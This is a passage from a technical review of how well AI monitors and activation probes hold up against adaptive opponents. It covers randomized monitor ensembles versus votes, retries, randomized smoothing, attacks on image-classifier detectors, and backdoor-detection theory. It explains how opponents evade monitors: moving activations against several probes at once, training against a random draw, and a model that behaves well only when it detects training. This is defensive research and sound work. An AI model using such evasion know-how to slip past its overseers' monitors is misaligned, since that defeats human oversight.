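Drawing a probe at random beats using a known one only for changes between t and about 1.75t. If the cosine were 0.9, the upper end would fall to 1.05t. Running all ten probes would catch every change in that range.

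### When a draw beats the best single monitor

For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a simple rule. Let η₁ and η₂ be the classifiers' adversarial risks, and let g be the share of cases in which an opponent can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. An even draw beats both classifiers exactly when

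g > |η₁ − η₂|

and its risk is then (η₁ + η₂ − g)/2. Otherwise, the defender should simply use the better classifier.

For example, suppose an opponent can evade monitor A in 30% of cases and monitor B in 40%. If g is 15%, an even draw lowers the risk to 27.5%. If g is 5%, an even draw has a risk of 32.5%, so always using A is better. A developer with two monitors only needs to compare always using A, always using B and drawing evenly, because at least one of these is as good as any uneven draw. Adding a weaker monitor can't help if its risk is more than twice that of the stronger one.

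With more classifiers, the risk can't fall below the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the kth-lowest risk among the individual classifiers. Choosing among five equally vulnerable monitors can therefore reduce the risk to a fifth of a single monitor's at best, and only if their weaknesses don't overlap.

### A vote is at least as good

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, a defender who can run every classifier doesn't need randomness. For any random choice among classifiers, some fixed weighted vote has an equal or lower adversarial risk. If the defender picks one of M monitors with equal probability, the candidate votes are the M rules of the form "flag if at least k monitors raise an alarm". The risk of the random pick is the average of these rules' risks, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than that.

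A monitor that either flags a case or doesn't makes this kind of decision. But the theorem adds misses and false alarms together, so the winning vote may have more of one and fewer of the other. A developer with a fixed limit on false alarms would have to check which votes stay within it. With three or more possible verdicts, the best classifier can be a random one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting further.

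An older theorem seems to imply the opposite. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues describe attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that this game has no stable pair of fixed strategies and that a suitable mixture of two classifiers beats any fixed one. The defender builds the mixture by finding the best attack on the first classifier and adding a second that is the best response to that attack.

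A small example in their paper shows the mechanism. An opponent has eight successful attacks on points near a classifier's boundary. Moving the boundary prevents five of those attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. Choosing with equal probability between the old classifier and a second one instead makes six of the old attacks work only half the time and adds three new ones that also work half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

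The two theorems are compatible because their opponents have different incentives. In Pinot and colleagues' game, the opponent incurs a penalty for each input it changes or for how far it moves the input. In the result about votes, changes within the limit carry no penalty. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) adds that a stable outcome exists, at least approximately, once both sides can randomize.

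### Early experiments

Randomized defenses are older than this theory. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) randomized both the training and use of spam and intrusion detectors and found that this made them more robust.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) proposed switching noise removers on and off at random between the layers of an image classifier. It argued that an attack prepared for one of 64 arrangements would meet that arrangement only once in 64 attempts, although the eight places it describes for a remover would give 256 arrangements. The argument assumes that an attack on one arrangement fails on the others. In the paper's test on a small network with three places, the most successful attack on one arrangement worked between 0.2%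 and 95.9% of the time on the others.

How well an attack carried over from one arrangement to the other depended almost entirely on the cosine between their gradients. Attacks carried over at a median rate of about 17% between networks trained to have perpendicular gradients, compared with 92% between networks trained to have parallel ones. The number of monitors in a draw is therefore a poor guide to the protection it gives, since ten monitors with similar gradients may be hardly better than one.

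Pinot and colleagues tested their mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under attack, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt the defense with another network and measured 61.1% with the old type of test but only 40.7% with a better one. That was worse than a single classifier, which scored 45.7%.

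The old test followed the gradient of the average loss. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this amounts to attacking a single averaged classifier, which the defender may never use. Suppose two perpendicular probes both score a case 0.8 above their thresholds, and the activation can move by a distance of 1. Moving it directly against the average of the probes lowers both scores by 0.71, so both still raise an alarm. Moving it directly against one probe lowers that probe's score by 1 and evades it. A test that tries only the average would show perfect detection, although choosing between the probes at random with equal odds guarantees only 50%.

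They also tested three classifiers trained to have different weaknesses. Each resisted about 87% of attacks designed for the others but failed completely against attacks designed for itself. If no attack had worked on two of them at once, choosing one at random with equal probability would have been right two times in three. It was right 43.4% of the time under the old test and 14.9% under the better test.

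In their later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag got modest gains by training each new classifier against attacks on the whole random ensemble. With five small networks, accuracy under attack rose from 42.0% to 47.4%. With four larger networks, choosing one at random gave 52.13%, while running all four gave 52.15% and took four times as much computation. This supports choosing monitors at random to save computation when each monitor takes a lot of computation to run.

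Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights reached 45.8%, which lowered the error rate from 58% to 54%. In theory, five networks of roughly equal strength with entirely separate weaknesses could have lowered it to about 12%. As with the pairs of monitors discussed earlier, changing the random seed did little to give the networks separate weaknesses.

### Training against a random draw

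A user may face a draw only a few times, but a training run faces it thousands of times. Suppose training penalizes the score zᵢ of a newly drawn probe at each step. The expected gradient is

Σ qᵢ ∇zᵢ = ∇(Σ qᵢ zᵢ)

which is the gradient of the probes' weighted average score. With ten equally likely probes and 1,000 steps, each probe comes up about 100 times. If the steps are small, the total effect is close to that of 1,000 steps against the average. The draws add noise, but the noise largely cancels out.

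In the example with two perpendicular probes, a move of length 1 against the average evaded neither, but a move of length 1.13 evades both. Training has no fixed limit on how far it can move an activation. Continued training can therefore pass that distance, regardless of which probe is chosen next, unless moving further eventually reduces the penalty by less or the task holds the activations in place.

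A developer could instead draw once, before training starts, to decide which monitors to use in training and which to hold out. But as the earlier calculation for held-out probes showed, this gives limited protection if the held-out probes resemble the ones used in training.

The similarity between refitted probes depends partly on how much data they learn from. The average cosine of 0.25 comes from Wehner and Fritz, who fitted each probe to only 500 examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes a comparison with far more data. Researchers fitted two sets of probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, to separate halves of a dataset, each with about 88,000 words, and used the weights to trace how the concept developed during the model's training. The results from the two halves had a median correlation of 0.93 and showed the same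 turning point in 23 of 24 layers.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a correlation between such curves and the other is a cosine between weights. But they would both make sense if small samples leave random errors in a probe's weights and larger samples remove them. More data would then make each probe more accurate and more like the others. Keeping the exact weights secret would achieve little, because anyone with similar data could estimate what the probes have in common.

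### Retries

The value of a draw also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If one alarm ends the attempt, repetition favors the defender. If failures are free, it favors the opponent. For five attempts with independent outcomes, the difference is large:

| Detection rate per attempt | At least one alarm in five | An alarm on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 3% |
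| 0.91 | More than 99.99% | 62% |

The middle column applies when a harmful task takes five steps and a single alarm leads a person to stop it. Even the weak guarantee of 0.2 is useful in this case, but only if the defender draws a new monitor at every step. If each monitor always catches one of two possible changes and always misses the other, a defender who draws once for the whole task has a 50% chance of catching an opponent who keeps using the same change, no matter how many steps there are.

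The last column applies when a user can try again without consequences and needs to succeed only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". If a random defense handles an input correctly with probability p, it handles all N repetitions correctly with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, the probability of handling 100 repetitions correctly is 37%. A defense with fixed random numbers gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input doesn't help.

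Fixed defenses have that advantage only when the opponent repeats exactly the same attack. Suppose the opponent in the perfect-monitor example tries each of the two changes once. A fixed monitor, even a secret one, will miss one of them, whereas drawing a new monitor at random for each attempt catches both a quarter of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues study the long-run error rate and don't analyze retries, so their theorems don't show which kind of defense is better against a persistent opponent.

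Developers can penalize failed attempts, for example by suspending accounts after an alarm, and limit what each failure reveals. Some defenses return distorted scores to confuse anyone who sends repeated queries. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found that one such defense kept 61.7% accuracy in an ordinary test but only 41.5% when the test accounted for the distortion. They propose a better distortion, but hiding a monitor's scores from users removes that source of information entirely.

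Training is close to the worst case for the defender. The Countdown runs described earlier each involved about 77,000 attempts, and no alarm ended a run. An alarm only lowered the reward, which led the training algorithm to make the flagged attempts less likely.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomness can also help a defender prove that small changes won't alter a verdict. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed answer can't change under any alteration shorter than

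R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and p₂ is the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the function used earlier for bell curves. For a yes-or-no classifier, p₂ is 1 − p₁, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5, R is 1.16 when 99% of the copies get the same answer and 0.64 when 90% do.

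The guarantee holds for any classifier, and no larger radius is possible from these shares alone. In practice, the defender must estimate the shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5.

For a linear probe, smoothing changes nothing. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the most common verdict is the probe's original verdict. The certified radius is simply the distance from the activation to the boundary:

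R = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

The first probe in the introduction had weights (1.5, 0.5, −1), and its score was 1. If the alarm threshold is 0, the distance to the threshold is 1/√3.5, or about 0.53. With noise of σ = 1, about 70% of noisy copies would stay above the threshold, and the smoothing formula gives 0.53 again. Smoothing can improve only nonlinear probes, or the combination of a probe with the model's layers below it.

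The certificate also covers only changes to the quantity that the noise was added to. If noise is added to the activations, the certificate holds for activation changes up to size R, but it doesn't specify how many words a user can edit. It would be hard to certify a radius large enough to cover even the ordinary typos discussed earlier. The certificate also doesn't protect against training, which can move the activations by more than R.

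A smoothed classifier doesn't have to use random noise after deployment. Lucas and colleagues reused the same noise for every input and found this about as robust as random noise once the classifier averaged around five noisy copies. Another defense adds noise to an image and then cleans the image. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Most of the protection therefore came from the averaging or the cleaning.

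*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this with a proof that a majority vote over enough random copies, chosen in advance, is nearly as robust as the original random classifier. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the opponent can make. A fixed vote also produces the same result every time for a given input, so someone investigating an alarm can reproduce it.

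### Recent evidence

The most favorable recent test of random selection concerns people who adapt to a decision rule, as loan applicants might. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), people know each classifier's probability of being chosen, but not which one will be. On three datasets, choosing between two decision trees with equal probability beat the best fixed classifier when changing one's data was moderately difficult. The random classifier also stayed robust when people pooled their observations, while a secret fixed one didn't. Pooling reveals the fixed rule, but with a random classifier it reveals only the probabilities, which people already knew.

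Smoothing has been tested on internal representations, but not on monitors of language models. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones that first identify concepts a person can understand, adding noise to the representations inside both. On bird photographs, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy and larger certified radii. On an easier dataset, both had 100% accuracy at every noise level, so that test didn't show which was better.

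No published study appears to have directly tested randomly selected activation probes against an opponent who knows each probe's chance of being selected but not which were selected. Wehner and Fritz come closest. They compared random selection with a fixed rotation, but as ways to train a model, and they didn't measure how often a secret random selection would catch an opponent.

A useful test would compare a random draw with a vote of the same probes, at the same false-alarm rate and against opponents who adapt to each method. Probes take so little compute that the draw would be worth using only if it caught more than the vote, and there is little theoretical reason to expect that.

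## What adversarial-robustness research says about separate detectors

Researchers have been testing separate detectors against adaptive opponents for much longer with image classifiers than with language models. Usually, a classifier labels a picture, and a detector flags pictures that someone has altered to cause a mistake. The opponent can make only small changes, so a person would still give the picture its original label. To succeed, the opponent has to make the classifier mislabel the picture without the detector flagging it. Researchers hoped that few changes would do both.

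### A detector attached to a classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of an image classifier. Like today's monitors, the detector read activations, but it looked for tampering rather than bad behavior. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, where it labeled 91.3% of test pictures correctly, and froze it. Then they made an altered copy of each training picture and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals.

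The detector worked well against attackers who ignored it. Whenever the alterations pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, the detector was right more than 80% of the time on an even mix of original and altered pictures. It also recognized some kinds of alteration it hadn't trained on, mainly ones that resembled those in its training data or were easier to spot.

A detector trained this way is static, because its training examples aren't adapted to it. Against attackers who took the detector into account, its accuracy fell close to 50% in some settings, no better than guessing. Metzen and colleagues therefore trained a dynamic detector, continually making new altered pictures meant to fool both the current detector and the classifier. Its accuracy stayed above 70% in every setting they tried.

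They suggest two reasons for the improvement. Fewer images may fool both networks, or the images that do may be scattered too irregularly for an attacker to find easily. The second kind of protection fails once an attacker has a better search method. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, notes that many later detectors failed once researchers tailored their tests to those detectors.

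### Training the detector harder

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) returned to the dynamic approach in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* with a more separate detector, a full-sized network that has its own weights and takes the picture itself as input. They left the classifier unchanged and trained only the detector. In each training batch, half the pictures were originals and half were altered to fool both networks.

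Before this training, the detectors had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on ordinary alterations but averaged at most 0.13 on adapted ones. Afterwards, the average AUROC was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the opponent's average success rate fell from between 84% and 99% to at most 2%. Success rates reached up to 17% when the alterations were smaller than those used in training.

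Lapid and colleagues argue that their method does not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, the system rejects one ordinary picture in twenty.

They also found that the search for an alteration that would fool the detector now stalled after a few steps. It could stall because no such alteration existed or because the search couldn't reach one that did. Metzen and colleagues' two explanations are hard to tell apart with this kind of test.

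### Looking for inconsistent layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that is trained only on unaltered images and relies on how a disturbance grows as it passes through the classifier. They compared adversarial alterations with harmless ones, such as cropping, across 12 combinations of dataset and model. At least one layer amplified the disturbance beyond its normal range in 88% of adversarial cases and 4% of harmless ones. In the adversarial cases, the largest jump averaged 70% of the total amplification.

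The detector can't measure these jumps directly, because it never sees the original picture. Instead, it combines two scores:

- The recovery score checks whether earlier layers agree with the last one. Small networks learn to reconstruct earlier activations from the last activation, and the score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
- The output score checks the answer itself. The detector transforms the picture slightly, in a way that it has learned leaves answers on ordinary pictures stable. The score is high when the answer moves a lot compared with the activations.

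Yun and colleagues convert each score to a position on a standard bell curve according to its rank among unaltered pictures, then square the positions and add them. A picture at +2 on one score and +1 on the other gets 4 + 1 = 5. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as much as an unusually high one.

The scores complement each other. On one kind of alteration, the recovery score had an AUROC of 0.85 and the output score had 0.97, but the recovery score did better than the output score on three others. The combined score reached at least 0.96 on all five kinds in the CIFAR-10 test.

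The adapted tests were much harder. Yun and colleagues attacked pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly and counted how often the label stayed correct or the detector raised an alarm. They also replaced the classifier with one trained to resist alterations.

| System | Withstood, 5% false alarms | Withstood, 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, ordinary classifier | 21–23% | 44–54% |
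| Earlier detector, ordinary classifier | – | 19% |
| New detector, resistant classifier | 93–94% | 94–95% |
| Earlier detector, resistant classifier | – | 93% |

The new detector beats the earlier one by at least 25 percentage points with an ordinary classifier, but by at most about 2 points with a resistant classifier. Most of the protection in the last two rows therefore seems to come from the classifier.

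The same study directly measured whether a second objective hinders the opponent. For 1,000 altered pictures, it compared the direction that makes the classifier more wrong with the direction that lowers the recovery score. The median cosine was −0.76, so the two goals nearly always conflicted. By the formula given earlier for lowering several probes' scores at once, achieving two goals with that cosine requires a change about 2.9 times as long as achieving either alone, compared with 1.4 times for unrelated goals. Under that linear approximation, though, some change achieves both goals unless the directions are exactly opposite. The low figures in the first row of the table are what we would expect if the conflict makes evasion harder but an opponent can often still achieve both goals.

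### From a detector at ε to a classifier at ε/2

Tramèr proved that detecting an altered picture and labeling it correctly are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time is unlimited, although detection seems easier.

Call a classifier with a detector robust at distance ε for a given picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. From this system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and gives the right label for every version within ε/2. It works as follows:

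1. Run the system on the picture. If the system accepts it, return the label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of that picture, or a random label if there is none.

To see why this works, let x be the original and x̂ an altered version at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search looks for a picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts. It always finds one, because x itself meets both conditions. Any such x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also right.

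Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can notice up to two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

The new classifier's failure rate at distance ε/2 is no higher than the original system's at distance ε. For example, if the original system fails on 10% of pictures at ε, the new classifier fails on at most 10% at ε/2.

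The proof doesn't depend on what the detector reads. The construction submits pictures to the system and uses only the answers, and the only geometric fact it needs is about distances between pictures. The detector could therefore read pixels, a middle layer, or features that don't affect the classifier's output. Better features may still produce a better detector, but if that detector resists every change up to ε, it can also be used to classify pictures correctly under changes up to half that size.

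Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any picture within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. So with unlimited computing time, adding a detector can at most double the distance at which a system is robust for a given failure rate.

The theorem's main limitation is that the search in step 2 may take an impractical amount of computing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier is equally robust. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data and there is growing evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing.

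This makes the theorem a useful check on claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. The reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One detector was guaranteed 37% accuracy against changes of up to 8 brightness levels (out of 255) per pixel, and one classifier was guaranteed 39% against changes of up to 4.

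The same check raises doubts about Lapid and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, their detectors missed about 2% of adapted attacks on average when each pixel could change by up to 16 levels. The detectors also rejected 5% of ordinary pictures, and the classifiers had error rates of up to 7.6%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves at least 85%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier that is about 85% accurate against changes of up to 8 levels. The best classifiers that Tramèr lists reached 79% at 4 levels and 59% at 10. Classifiers have improved since 2021, so the gap is probably smaller now. Still, either training the detectors produced a large advance in robust classification, or the tests missed alterations that would have worked.

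### Detecting a hidden trigger

Tramèr's theorem covers small changes to the input of a fixed system. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead consider a change to the model. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. They study whether a defender can recognize the trigger when it arrives, using a game with four steps:

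1. The attacker chooses a source of ordinary inputs and a function f that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share p of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

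The defender can inspect the function in full. The random draw in step 2 makes defense possible. Without it, the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and nothing would distinguish the original from the other.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can collect the function's answers on about 1/(5p) random inputs, learn a new function from them, and use it to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. If p is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and at least 80% of samples contain no input on which f and f* disagree. The defender learns an approximation of f from those samples, even if the function under inspection is f*.

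The limits of this strategy depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions available to the attacker, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that near-certain detection is possible exactly when p is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Linear classifiers of activations with 4,096 entries have a VC dimension of 4,097, so for near-certain detection the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one ordinary input in 4,000. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because a function that changes its answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else has to be unusual for its class.

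The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so without limits on computing time, defense is about as hard as learning. When computing time is limited, a defender can still efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can efficiently learn, as well as at least one specially constructed class that no algorithm can efficiently learn.

A defender can avoid learning when the model is a decision tree. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and the trigger reaches a leaf a questions deep in the original tree and b questions deep in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves, which is at least a share 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees disagree on at most a share p = 1/2^60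 of inputs, then a + b is at least 60, so one of the leaves is at least 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million gets that far. The defender can therefore check how deep an input goes and treat a deep leaf as strong evidence of a backdoor.

This defense is the most similar to an activation monitor, because it examines how the function computes its answer rather than the answer itself.

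Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for circuits in general, even with the complete circuit to inspect. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and circuits of moderate size can represent any efficient computation. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that someone can scramble circuits so thoroughly that no efficient method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behavior.

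A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves this for functions that are close to linear and for some broader classes. Suppose a function should return 3x, but a backdoor makes it return 100 when x = 5. The defender can pick a random number, say 2, and compute f(7) − f(2) = 21 − 6 = 15, which is the right answer for x = 5. Both queries avoid the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to know where it is. This works only if a simple rule relates the function's values to one another, and a language model is unlikely to satisfy such a rule.

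### How much applies to language-model monitors

These tests support the earlier warning about judging monitors by recorded attacks, whether the monitor reads a middle layer, like Metzen and colleagues' detector, or the raw input, like Lapid and colleagues'.

Tramèr's theorem applies to text only in a limited way. It needs a measure of distance, such as the number of changed words. If no monitor can correctly judge 90% of requests after any four word changes, then no monitor can withstand any eight at that rate, even if it may also reject suspicious text. But users don't have to stay close to an existing request. Changing a single word can also make a harmful request harmless, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

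Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, drop the limit on distance and instead limit both sides' computing resources, so Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply. When one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools every weaker defender or a defense that withstands every weaker attacker. Among tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, they construct one that has neither when the advantage is slightly smaller. Their defense for classification flags inputs on which two classifiers disagree, and a disagreement reveals an error only if there is a single right answer. On the constructed task, a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input succeeds, even though every model fixed in advance fails.

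There is also a theoretical argument for reading a model's internals. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under a cryptographic assumption that, for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't ensure safety. That favors activation monitors over text filters that use little compute, but the result for circuits shows that access to the internals isn't always enough.

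None of these theorems covers training against a monitor. Tramèr's proof compares the answers that one fixed system gives to several inputs, but a weight update produces a different system. The calculation for the recovery score doesn't cover training either, because training can also change the later layers, as noted for the linear model.

The backdoor game does allow the model to change, but only on a tiny share of ordinary inputs and for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues intend it as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it sees signs of being in training. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because training, not a random draw, would determine what triggers the bad behavior. A defense that learns a fresh copy of the model might therefore learn the same behavior again. They expect defenses that examine the computation, like the one for decision trees,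 to transfer better, but they have few examples.

The negative results also don't indicate how often real monitors fail. A single family of circuits that defeats every efficient defender is enough to prove that no such defender works for all circuits of moderate size, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) points out that an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data can only use a trigger that training can learn, which excludes the cryptographically hard ones. Less extreme kinds of scrambling could still arise in trained networks, but developers could inspect the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do.

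Yun and colleagues use a rule that guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate for typical cases and needs only harmless examples. With 5,000 harmless scores and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st lowest score. A new harmless score from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 5,001 positions among the old ones, and only 250 of those are above the threshold. In their test, the detector flagged 5.6% of new harmless pictures. It could flag far too many when the pictures came from a different source, but a new threshold brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. The rule doesn't guarantee a limit on misses, because an opponent chooses which harmful cases the monitor sees.
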